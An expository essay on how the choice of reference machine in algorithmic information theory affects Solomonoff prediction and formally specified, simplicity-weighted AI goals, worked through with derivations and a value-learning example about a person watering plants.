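# How the Choice of Reference Machine and Encoding Changes Formally Specified AI Goals

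## Program length, reference machines and goals that depend on them

Algorithmic information theory measures how complicated an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s, Solomonoff while looking for a general theory of prediction. Researchers have since used it to specify idealised artificial agents and, in some cases, what an agent should want. Such proposals contain a simplicity prior, a rule that gives more weight to hypotheses about the world, guesses at somebody's values or possible observers when they have shorter descriptions.

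A program's length depends on the machine or language it is written for. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem, under which switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. But its discoverers had strings and predictions in mind, not AI goals. Whether the reassurance extends to goals depends on what the constant is, how large it can get, and where a proposal uses program lengths.

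### Machines, programs and codes

In 1936 Alan Turing described a hypothetical computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite list of rules. Each list of rules defines a different Turing machine, such as one that adds numbers or one that prints the digits of pi. Since the list is finite, it can be written as a string of bits, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses this to arrange all Turing machines in a sequence T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on. A universal machine takes a number i and a string x, and does whatever T_i would do with x. Python and Lisp are universal in the same sense. There are infinitely many universal machines, and they can all compute the same things. The reference machine is the universal machine on which somebody chooses to measure program lengths, and a program is an input that makes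 it print something and halt.

Programs in this theory must form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. Bédard's example uses the codewords 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. A reader can split 0111010110 from left to right, without commas, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, which spells ADABC. If the codewords for A, B, C and D were 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. To mark where any string ends, one can put as many zeros in front of it as it has bits, followed by a 1. The string 101 then becomes 0001101, which is unambiguous but more than twice as long.

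Prefix-free codes obey Kraft's inequality, which states that the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is the codeword's length, is at most 1. For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Because of this limit, 2^(−L) can be treated as a probability. If a machine reads its program from tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the tosses spell out a particular program of length L is 2^(−L).

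### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on the reference machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits. The first is a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print, while the second is random, so the shortest program for it is a print command containing all thousand digits.

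Most strings, like the random number, have no program much shorter than themselves. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, shows this by counting. There are 2^k strings of k bits but fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so some strings have no shorter program. Among strings of any fixed length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can compute K_U for every string, and file compressors give only an upper estimate.

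Solomonoff's universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities. It gives each program of length L the weight 2^(−L), and each string the total weight of all programs that print it. If three programs print x, with lengths of 5, 7 and 7 bits, the weight of x is 1/32 + 1/128 + 1/128, or 3/64. The shortest program contributes two thirds of that. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out the general theorem that the sum always lies within constant factors of the shortest program's weight, 2^(−K_U(x)), where the factors depend on the machine. People therefore often use 2^(−K) directly as the prior.

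The same method works for hypotheses about the world if there is an encoding, which is a rule for writing each hypothesis as a string or program. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits then starts with 1/1024 of the weight of one that takes 10 bits.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. U can imitate V, which means that there is a fixed string q, an interpreter for V written for U, such that U prints on input qp whatever V prints on input p. Now let p be the shortest program for x on V. The combined string qp is a program for x on U, and its length is |q| + K_V(x), where |q| is the length of q. The shortest program on U can't be longer than this one, so

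K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |q|.

The argument also runs the other way, with an interpreter r for U written for V, and gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |r|. If c is the larger of |q| and |r|, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

Neither interpreter depends on x, so one constant covers all strings. The compiler constant is the number of extra bits one machine needs to imitate another, and there is one for each direction. Kolmogorov was not very concerned about its size. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) cites his remark that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, uniquely defined.

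The proof requires U to accept V's programs unchanged after a fixed header. A machine that runs a program only if its user has typed it out twice can still compute everything, but every complexity on it is double what it would be without that requirement, and no constant bounds the difference. The theorem uses "universal" in a sense that excludes such machines.

A related failure affects priors over hypotheses. One could weight a hypothesis by the probability that random code describes it, which seems at least as natural as weighting it by 2^(−K). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an argument, credited there to Cole Wyeth, that changing the universal machine can alter this prior by more than any constant factor. The predictions from the two priors still agree up to a constant factor, even though the weights on individual hypotheses do not.

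The theorem is also weaker than the phrase "up to a constant" suggests, because the constant depends on the pair of machines being compared. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if two machines are fixed and a string grows, its complexity per symbol converges to the same value on both, since c stays the same while the length increases. For a fixed string, however, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", depending on which machines are chosen. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that if one string is simpler than another on some machine, one can build a second universal machine that reverses their order.

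In a prior, the constant appears in an exponent, so a difference of c bits can multiply the raw weight of a hypothesis by 2^c. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one can contribute another factor of 2^c, so *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the ratio between the priors of two machines by 4^c. If the compiler constant is 100 bits, which would be very short for an everyday interpreter, that bound is about 10^60.

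### Müller's million coin tosses

Müller illustrates the size of the problem with an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. It uses an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, that most people would accept as simple, and a string s that records a million tosses of a fair coin. U_nice almost certainly has no short program for s (if it does, the tosses are repeated), so the universal prior on U_nice gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000).

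Now build a second machine, U_bad, with these rules:

- on input 0, print s;
- on input 1 followed by y, do what U_nice does on y;
- on the empty input, or on 0 followed by anything, print nothing.

U_bad outputs the string s on input 0, and on any input that starts with 1, it runs the rest as a program on U_nice. U_bad is therefore universal. Random input bits start with 0 half the time, and some inputs that start with 1 also produce s, so the probability of s on U_bad is more than one half. The complexity of s is about a million bits on U_nice and one bit on U_bad.

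The two machines are consistent with the invariance theorem. Imitating U_nice on U_bad takes one extra bit, while imitating U_bad on U_nice takes about a million, because the program must include a copy of s. The larger number bounds how much a string's complexity can differ between the machines, and the difference for s is nearly that large. Every other string is exactly one bit more complex on U_bad and half as probable, so someone who compared the machines on a sample of ordinary strings would notice nothing wrong.

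The figure of a million is also arbitrary. Each pair of machines has its own compiler constant, but no number is large enough for all pairs. For any bound B, only finitely many strings have programs of B + 1 bits or fewer on U_nice, so some string needs a longer program. If another machine prints that string on the one-bit input 0, the compiler constant for running its programs on U_nice must exceed B.

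U_bad is contrived, and Müller, who later looked for a principle that would rule it out, calls it unnatural. But the current theory treats all universal machines alike. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that for any string, some machine gives it a complexity of 1, but they regard this as "more of a philosophical nuisance", confined to machines designed by someone who already knew the string. They assume a reference machine without such biases and concede that no rigorous definition of one exists.

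Most work in the field doesn't settle which reference machine to use. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and to treat the choice among them as largely insignificant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead favors agreement, arguing that the specific choice matters little if everyone uses one conspicuous machine with short addresses for the constructions that the proofs use. This is a reasonable convention for stating theorems, but it doesn't make the agreed machine correct about anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its use of the universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

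### Where program length enters a goal

A formally specified goal is written as mathematics, completely enough that the formula alone determines which of two outcomes is better. "Make people happy" is not formally specified, but "maximise the sum of the numbers that arrive on this channel, with later numbers counting for less" is, and it contains no simplicity prior. A simplicity-based goal is a formally specified goal whose definition includes such a prior, so what counts as success depends on program lengths.

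Discussions of such proposals tend to run together three places where a simplicity prior can sit.

It can sit in the agent's beliefs. The standard case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe as follows. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it works with a universal mixture, a weighted average of all environments in a very broad computable class:

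ξ = Σ w_ν · ν, with weights such as w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)),

where ν runs over the environments. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected reward under ξ. Program length affects what the agent expects to happen and therefore what it does. The reward itself comes from outside, and a change of machine leaves untouched what the agent is trying to get.

The prior can also be part of the definition of what the agent should value. Suppose designers cannot write down what a person wants, so they instruct an AI to maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The AI must use the function with the shortest program among those that fit a record of the person's choices. Suppose two candidates fit equally well. On one reference machine the first takes 500 bits and the second 520, which under a prior of 2^(−K) gives odds of about a million to one for the first. On another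 machine, which has a built-in command for something the second candidate uses, the lengths are 505 and 480 bits, and the odds are about 33 million to one for the second. Neither length changes by more than 40 bits, the size of five characters of plain text, but two AIs built on these machines would pursue different goals even if they agreed on every fact about the world.

Finally, the prior can sit in the score by which others judge the agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns in every computable environment, weighted by the universal prior:

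Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V(π, ν),

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that the policy can expect in environment ν. If one policy does well in environments that are simple on U and another does well in environments that are simple on V, the two machines can rank the policies in opposite orders. Neither policy has changed. AIXI gets the highest possible score when its beliefs and the score use the same mixture, which follows almost directly from the two definitions and gives no independent support to the choice of machine.

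Much of the disagreement appears in Hutter's own papers. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) treat dependence on the machine as a minor flaw in a theory of prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) accept this for prediction but argue that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, where the prior governs action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds that requiring a short interpreter on some trusted machine only shifts the problem to choosing which machine to trust.

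People disagree about how much the choice of reference machine matters for goals defined by program length. Some argue that sensible machines have short interpreters for one another, so designers can pick any of them and expect much the same result. Others argue that observations can correct a predictor that started with a poor machine, but that a goal defined by program length may have nothing to correct it, in which case a difference of a few bits can decide what the agent pursues.

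## Why prediction tolerates a change of machine

Observations can correct a predictor that starts with a poor reference machine, and the total extra error from the poor start has a known maximum. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each bit the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. The predictor is the universal mixture ξ, taken over computable sources of bits instead of AIXI's environments, with the same weights, w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)). A source can be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of pi, or random, like a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

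### The dominance inequality

Let μ be the source that actually produces the data, and let x be any finite string of bits. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x).

No term in this sum is negative, and one of the terms is w_μ · μ(x). The sum is therefore at least as large as that term:

ξ(x) ≥ w_μ · μ(x) for every x.

This is the dominance inequality, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls it the central ingredient in the proof that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. The weight w_μ doesn't depend on x, so if the true source has a 300-bit program, the mixture assigns the data at least 2^(−300) times the probability that the true source assigns them, however long the data are.

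### From dominance to a limit on errors

One way to score a predictor is by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that then arrived, its loss is log2(1/p) bits. That is 0 if it was certain and right, 1 if it gave even odds, and about 6.6 if it gave the bit a probability of one percent. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to log2(1/ξ(x)). Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

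log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + K(μ).

Over the whole run, then, the mixture loses at most K(μ) bits more than somebody who knew the true source from the start.

If the source is deterministic, someone who knows the source has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most K(μ). Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss increases by at least one bit. It therefore makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses, even on an infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence.

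Even somebody who knows a random source will sometimes guess wrong, so the useful measure is the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared gaps over all steps is at most ln 2 times K(μ), or about 0.69 K(μ). Because this bound is finite, the gaps shrink towards zero with probability one, and the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones.

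The log-loss result doesn't require the world to be computable. Sterkenburg points out that every computable source also defines a prediction method, and the same inequality limits how far the mixture can fall behind that method on any sequence. He adds that convergence needs only dominance, which holds for any positive weights, and he doubts that Occam's razor contributes to it. This helps explain why prediction tolerates a change of machine, since program lengths affect the size of the limit but not whether it is finite.

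### The effect of a different machine

Now replace the reference machine U with V, and let c be the compiler constant. Since K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c, the limit on wrong guesses rises by at most c. One can also compare the two predictors directly. Each source's weight on V is at least 2^(−c) times its weight on U, and so

ξ_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · ξ_U(x) for every x.

On a string of any length, the total log loss of the predictor on V is at most c bits more than that of the predictor on U, and the same holds with the machines exchanged. A factor of 2^c in the weights adds only c bits because the loss is logarithmic.

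If a computable source generates the data, both predictors converge to its probabilities with probability one, and therefore to each other. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. No program can print such a sequence, because both predictors converge to correct predictions on every computable sequence.

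The limit also doesn't determine when the extra errors occur. Suppose that on U a program that prints zeros forever takes 10 bits, and one that prints a million zeros and then only ones takes 40. On V the lengths are reversed. If these are the only two hypotheses and the data are all zeros, both fit the first million bits perfectly, and the predictor on V keeps giving odds of about a billion to one for the switch. After a million correct guesses, it predicts a 1 with great confidence, but a 0 arrives and refutes the false hypothesis. This single error adds about 30 bits of loss. No one can calculate a time by which such errors must have ended. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the mixture's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

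### What 200 bits cost

Suppose the compiler constant is 200 bits and a deterministic source has a 300-bit program on U and a 500-bit program on V. In 100,000 bits of data, the predictor on U makes at most 300 wrong guesses, or 0.3 percent, and the predictor on V makes at most 500, or 0.5 percent. That difference is negligible for most purposes.

With 50 bits of data, both limits are larger than the number of guesses, so they guarantee nothing. For a simpler source whose program takes 20 bits on U and 220 on V, the predictor on U must get at least 30 of the 50 guesses right, while the predictor on V could get every one wrong.

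A handicap of 200 bits means the odds start at 2^200 to one, or about 10^60 to one, against the true hypothesis. If it predicts every bit correctly with certainty while its rival gives each bit a probability of one half, each bit of data doubles the odds in its favor. After 50 bits it is still behind by 2^150 to one, and after 200 the two are level. Evidence accumulates more slowly when the rival's predictions are closer to the truth. If the truth is a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and the rival is a fair coin, each toss supplies only 0.029 bits of evidence on average, so cancelling the handicap takes about 6,900 tosses. Fifty tosses supply about 1.5 bits, and 100,000 supply about 2,900.

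Shane Legg and Tim Tyler once debated in an online comment thread whether constants of this size matter. Legg argued that many simple Turing machines can simulate one another with a few hundred bits of input, which is a serious problem only for somebody with a few bytes of data, and that any Bayesian method depends heavily on its prior when data are scarce. With a few kilobytes or more, he said, the constant would hardly matter. Tyler objected that the constant has no limit unless somebody restricts the choice of machines. He added that even 100 bits is a factor of 2^100, which could decide between short theories of the kind scientists use. Legg replied that a moderate amount of data outweighs that factor.

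If the machines are simple, Legg is right about forecasting. Tyler is also right about theories, because kilobytes of data may contain only a few bits of evidence between two theories that have made nearly the same predictions so far. But this does little harm to a predictor, which can use either theory for as long as they agree. In a mailing-list thread with Demski, Tyler himself called the choice of machine "not a huge deal". A participant also remarked that a universal prior remains universal after an update on data, so the result can be regarded as a new universal machine with more knowledge built in. On this view, learning gradually replaces a bad reference machine with a better one.

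### Predictors that approximate the mixture

The universal mixture ξ cannot be computed, because K is uncomputable. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng determine how much of the guarantee still holds for a predictor ρ that only approximates ξ, as a neural network trained on the outputs of a universal machine might. They measure the approximation error by η, the number of bits by which ρ's expected log loss exceeds ξ's on sequences drawn from ξ.

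Their worst-case result covers each source separately. The total squared error of ρ on a source μ is at most about

1.1 · (log2(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ),

which is of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)). For the exact mixture the limit grows in proportion to K(μ), whereas here it can grow exponentially. No better general limit is possible, since for any positive η there are infinitely many sources on which some predictor within η of the mixture does that badly.

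The proof uses a string that is very improbable under ξ but that one particular source always produces. Li and Teng alter ρ so that it gives even odds for a long stretch after that string and otherwise agrees with ξ. If the string has probability 2^(−30) under ξ and η is 0.01 bits, the stretch can last more than ten million predictions. Hardly any sequence drawn from ξ reaches the stretch, so the average loss barely changes, but the particular source always reaches it, and ρ then gives even odds throughout.

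The average-case result is much milder. If the sources are drawn from the prior, the expected extra error of ρ is at most 0.69η. A predictor with an excellent average score can therefore be very poor on sources that had little weight in training.

A change of machine alters which sources have little weight. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained on the mixture from U and tested on sources drawn from the prior of V. Because prior weights can shift by a factor of up to 4^c, the limit on the extra error becomes of the order of

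c + 4^c · η.

The guaranteed limit still depends on the two machines and on η, but not on the source or the number of predictions. For an exact predictor, η is zero, so only a term proportional to c remains. For an approximate predictor, a compiler constant of 10 bits multiplies η by about a million, and a constant of 200 bits multiplies it by about 10^120. No training process could make η small enough to offset a factor that large. These are upper limits, and a real network may do far better, but the theory no longer supports the claim that a compiler constant of a few hundred bits is harmless.

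Designers who know in advance which machines matter can avoid the exponential factor. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from V's mixture, the limit for sources drawn from V's prior is of the order of log2(1/λ) + η/λ, with no dependence on c. For an equal blend of two machines, this is 1 + 2η. Mixtures over all machines are a more ambitious version of this idea and belong with the proposals for a natural machine.

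### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two standard defenses of the universal prior undermine each other. The first is that the prior's dependence on a reference machine doesn't make it arbitrary, because priors from different machines converge as data accumulate. The second is that the prior has computable approximations, even though nobody can compute the prior itself. But these approximations need not converge to one another, so somebody who relies on the second defense can't also use the first.

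The argument rests on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor p, it builds a sequence of bits D that starts with 0. Each later bit is the one to which p assigns the lower probability, given the bits so far (if the two are equally probable, either will do). Since p is computable, so is D, but p gives each bit after the first a probability of at most 1/2. The probability that p gives to the first n bits of D therefore at least halves with each new bit, so p gives the whole of D a probability of zero.

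Every computable approximation thus rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Suppose one includes a program for the digits of pi, while the other has a time limit that excludes all such programs. The first will soon predict the digits with near certainty, while the second may treat them as coin tosses forever. Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something a second prior rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards the greatest possible disagreement.

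Putnam's construction also limits where Li and Teng's theorems apply. The theorems show that if a predictor stays within a finite η of the universal mixture over an unlimited run, it makes a finite total error on every computable source. But a computable predictor makes an infinite total error on its own sequence D, which is computable. So no computable predictor stays within any finite η forever, and the theorems apply to real systems only up to a fixed number of predictions.

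One reply to Neth is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things. These would converge, but there would be some computable patterns that none of them could detect, which is what the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Another reply is that the approximations are only tools for calculation and the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

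A third reply is that more computing power brings any approximation closer to the ideal. Sterkenburg answers that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's construction applies to it. Otherwise, the procedure is not computable and we cannot carry it out. He agrees with Neth that two approximations may fail to converge even on data from a computable source, and he goes further by arguing that, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone specifies a machine, and he thinks designers would do better to consider directly which biases their method should have.

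The dilemma is less damaging when two approximations cover the same sources. The dominance inequality holds for any list of sources with positive weights, so the predictions of two mixtures over the same list still converge when the data come from a source on it. If the lists differ, raising V's limit on program length by c bits and allowing enough time to run an interpreter will add everything on U's list to V's. If c is 10, this means searching about a thousand times as many programs. If c is 200, the factor is about 10^60, so in practice the choice of machine determines which patterns a predictor can learn.

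## Why a goal can lack that protection

A goal that depends on program lengths may never be corrected by observations the way a predictor is, in which case the choice of machine can permanently determine what an AI does.

Daniel Dewey suggested a design of this kind in 2011. According to the LessWrong entry *value learning*, his agent has a pool of possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on its interactions so far, and chooses by the weighted values. The agent needs a starting probability for every candidate, and a simplicity prior supplies one. Before any evidence arrives, it picks the act with the highest total

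Σ 2^(−K_U(u)) · u(act),

where u runs over the candidate utility functions. The formulas and calculations below are original derivations from the invariance theorem, except where the text names a source.

### How far the odds can move

Alice waters her plants every morning. An AI that serves her considers two candidate utility functions for what she values. One, h, assigns utility to the health of the plants, and the other, t, to the time she spends tending them. The AI can install automatic irrigation, which scores higher under h, or leave the watering to Alice, which scores higher under t.

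Suppose the shortest program for h on machine U is 40 bits long and the shortest for t is 45. Real utility functions would need far longer programs, but the odds depend only on the difference in length. Here they are 2^(45−40), or 32 to 1, in favor of h.

Now replace U with V. Let a be the number of extra bits U needs to imitate V, and b the number V needs to imitate U. The invariance theorem gives

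K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + b and K_V(t) ≥ K_U(t) − a.

Subtracting one from the other gives

K_V(t) − K_V(h) ≥ K_U(t) − K_U(h) − (a + b).

The odds for h are 2 to the power of K(t) − K(h), so

odds on V ≥ odds on U · 2^(−(a+b)).

Exchanging h and t gives the matching upper limit. A change of machine can therefore multiply or divide the odds by as much as 2^(a+b). Rescaling contributes to Li and Teng's factor of 4^c but not to this one, because it cancels out of the odds. The exponent contains both constants because one candidate can get longer while the other gets shorter.

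With constants of 10 bits each way, h could grow to 50 bits and t could shrink to 35, which would lower the odds for h from 32:1 to 1:32,768. If the lengths changed in the opposite directions, the odds could rise to about 34 million to 1. The theorem gives only this range, and switching between a particular pair of machines may change the odds much less.

A machine built like Müller's U_bad shifts the odds much further. Suppose V prints t when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs the rest on U. On V, t takes one bit and h takes 41, so t is favored by 2^40 to 1, about a trillion to one. V needs one extra bit to imitate U. To imitate V, U needs a copy of t's 45-bit program and some instructions for when to use it, which might fit in a few hundred bits. Legg considered interpreters of that size harmless for prediction, and a rule that accepted every machine within a few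 hundred bits of U could accept V.

Legg's view is correct for a predictor on the same machine. Every data source's program is at most one bit longer on V than on U, so switching to V adds at most one bit to a predictor's total log loss, even over an unlimited run. But the same switch changes the odds between the two goals by a factor of 2^45.

If a utility function's program is many thousands of bits long, a machine that printed it on input 0 would need a long and conspicuous interpreter. But to reverse the odds, V only has to shorten t by six bits more than it shortens h, and a built-in command for one concept that t uses might do that.

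### When the choice flips

Odds alone don't determine the act, because the AI multiplies each weight by what is at stake for that candidate. Let D_h be the utility that h assigns to irrigation minus the utility it assigns to leaving things alone. Let D_t be the utility that t assigns to leaving things alone minus the utility it assigns to irrigation. Both are positive. The AI installs irrigation if

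2^(−K(h)) · D_h > 2^(−K(t)) · D_t,

or, after rearranging, if the odds for h are greater than D_t / D_h, the ratio of the stakes. The choice flips between two machines when this ratio lies between the odds on one and the odds on the other.

For example, h might give irrigation 10 and leaving things alone 4, while t gives them 1 and 13. The stakes are 6 under h and 12 under t, so their ratio is 2. On U, the odds of 32 exceed 2, so the AI installs irrigation. If the odds on V are 1/32,768, it leaves the watering to Alice. The same reversal occurs for every ratio between 1/32,768 and 32, including a ratio of 1, where the stakes are equal.

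A larger pool of candidates gives no extra protection. Let P be the total weighted advantage of irrigation under the candidates that score it higher, and N the total weighted advantage of leaving things alone under the rest. The AI installs irrigation if P is larger than N. Moving from U to V can divide a weight by at most 2^b or multiply it by at most 2^a, so the ratio P/N can change by a factor of up to 2^(a+b), just like the odds between two candidates.

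Using a weighted total can be safer than picking the single most probable candidate because it can favor a compromise, but only when the odds fall within a limited range. Suppose h gives irrigation 1 and leaving things alone 0, t does the reverse, and both give 0.9 to a system that waters only when Alice is away. The compromise wins if the odds for h are between 1/9 and 9. That range is only 6.3 bits wide, so a 20-bit shift can move the odds from one side of it to the other. At odds of 32 to 1, the AI installs full irrigation, but after a 20-bit shift to 1 to 32,768, it does nothing.

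The loss from using the wrong machine can also be large. If the AI on V leaves things alone, then N is at least as large as P on V, so N on U is at least 2^(−(a+b)) times P on U. If the constants sum to 20 bits, the AI could give up about a million times as much as it gains, measured by the weights on U. A predictor's loss is logarithmic, so it would rise by at most 10 bits, but here the factors multiply the stakes directly.

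### Evidence that leaves two goals tied

Take two hypotheses with weights w_1 and w_2 that give the same probability, ν(x), to every possible string of observations. Their combined contribution to the predictor's mixture is

w_1 · ν(x) + w_2 · ν(x) = (w_1 + w_2) · ν(x).

Only the sum of the weights appears, so a machine that moves weight from one to the other changes no prediction. The corresponding expression for Alice's two candidates is

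w_h · h(act) + w_t · t(act).

Here the division of weight matters whenever h and t rank the acts differently, even if both fit everything anyone has observed.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the evidence under h divided by its probability under t. If h and t both give a 99 percent probability that Alice will water her plants on any given morning, each morning's observation multiplies the odds by one. After 10,000 mornings, the odds for h are still 32 to 1 for the AI on U and 1 to 32,768 for the AI on V. The two AIs can therefore disagree about whether to install irrigation even though they make the same prediction about what Alice will do tomorrow.

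Observations eventually contradict a false forecast. A utility function only assigns values to outcomes, so no outcome can contradict it unless we also assume something about how Alice's behavior reflects her values.

Letting a goal depend on future evidence can help the AI correct a poor starting point. If Alice is likely to object under t but not under h, the AI can distinguish the candidates by asking her, or by installing the system and watching her reaction. But this won't help if the definition refers only to a fixed record of past choices, or if the AI's first act is irreversible. Some candidates also agree on every possible response, as when one reverses the sign of another's reward function and assumes that the person seeks the lowest reward. Even where informative evidence exists, an agent's beliefs may keep it from looking, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors.

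### When invariance is enough

Despite these problems, the invariance theorem does protect some goals.

One case is a goal that keeps using new evidence, provided the evidence separates the candidates. Suppose h is correct and each of Alice's choices adds an average of 0.1 bits in its favor. On the machine where h starts 15 bits behind, about 150 choices close the gap with t. If t has a thousand times as much at stake, the AI needs roughly another 10 bits, or 100 choices, before it acts on h. With compiler constants of 200 bits each way, h could start as much as 395 bits behind. At equal stakes, the AI would then need nearly 4,000 choices, or about 11 years at one informative choice a day.

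For any two machines, enough evidence will make them agree on these candidates, but no single amount is enough for all machines, because their constants have no upper limit. A person also makes only a finite number of choices, and many of them may be irrelevant to the decision the AI faces.

A large enough lead also protects a choice without further evidence. If h leads t by 25 bits on U and the constants sum to 20, h still leads by at least 5 bits on V. With unequal stakes, the lead must exceed the summed constants by the logarithm of the stakes ratio. For two 200-bit interpreters and equal stakes, the lead must exceed 400 bits. That is only 50 characters of plain text, but it is a large difference between two candidates that fit the same record.

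Designers would have trouble establishing such a lead. They can show that h is simple by producing a short program for it, but they also have to show that t has no short program, and somebody may later find one.

Finally, the choice of machine can stop mattering if a limit defines the goal. An AI might have to choose the plan that gives an endless record the lowest long-run complexity per symbol. If the larger compiler constant is 1,000 bits, two machines' values can differ by at most 0.001 bits per symbol after a million symbols. This bound shrinks toward zero as the record grows, so the machines agree on the limit whenever it exists.

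Leike and Hutter describe an agent with a similar guarantee, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which is a Bayesian agent with extra exploration. In every environment of the class, its average shortfall from the best value still available goes to zero, whichever machine supplies its prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, the agent must take exploratory actions that it knows are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap, where the best available value may be very low and easy to achieve. Because the standard concerns only the limit, it allows any finite period of bad behavior, which designers presumably care about.

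In a one-off selection, evidence doesn't accumulate and no limit is taken. An AI that must choose between a 40-bit and a 45-bit candidate is in the situation Sterkenburg describes for a fixed string, where the invariance theorem is weakest. The candidates don't get longer, so the compiler constants never become small relative to their lengths.

### Unbounded utilities and de Blanc's theorem

All of these conditions assume that the weighted totals are finite. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that this assumption fails for a large class of utility functions. His theorem concerns uncertainty about the environment for an agent with a single utility function.

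The agent sends whole numbers to an environment and receives whole numbers back. It has tested finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that matches the results. The prior must give each of these functions at least some positive probability that a program can calculate from the function's code. Universal priors satisfy this condition on every reference machine. According to the theorem, the expected utility of every untested input is undefined if the absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded, meaning its values stay between two fixed numbers.

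*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* explains this intuitively using programs that contain a copy of all past observations and then produce a world whose value depends on a number m. Specifying m takes about log2(m) bits, so the prior weight of such a program is proportional to 1/m. If the value is 2^m, the contribution for m = 10 is proportional to 1,024/10, or about 100. For m = 100, it is proportional to about 10^28. The contributions grow without limit, so they have no finite sum.

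De Blanc's proof covers utilities that grow much more slowly:

1. Fix an untested input k and list all programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program up to number n on the list produces on input k. He proves that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, like the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the most that programs of a given size can do before halting.
2. For each program n that halts on k, construct a hypothesis that reproduces all the agent's data. On untested inputs, it searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in size as program n's output on k. Because the utility is unbounded, the search succeeds.
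3. A computer can carry out this construction, so there is a computable upper limit on how fast the reciprocals of the hypotheses' probabilities grow. B exceeds that limit infinitely often.
4. For infinitely many hypotheses, the utility is therefore at least as large in size as one divided by the probability. Each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, and a series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

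Slow growth in the utility function doesn't prevent this, because the hypotheses can produce outputs large enough to compensate.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded above over the histories that are still possible, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function is also unbounded below, the expected utility is undefined. More data don't help. The environments in the proof predict the whole history so far with certainty, so observing it never lowers their probability.

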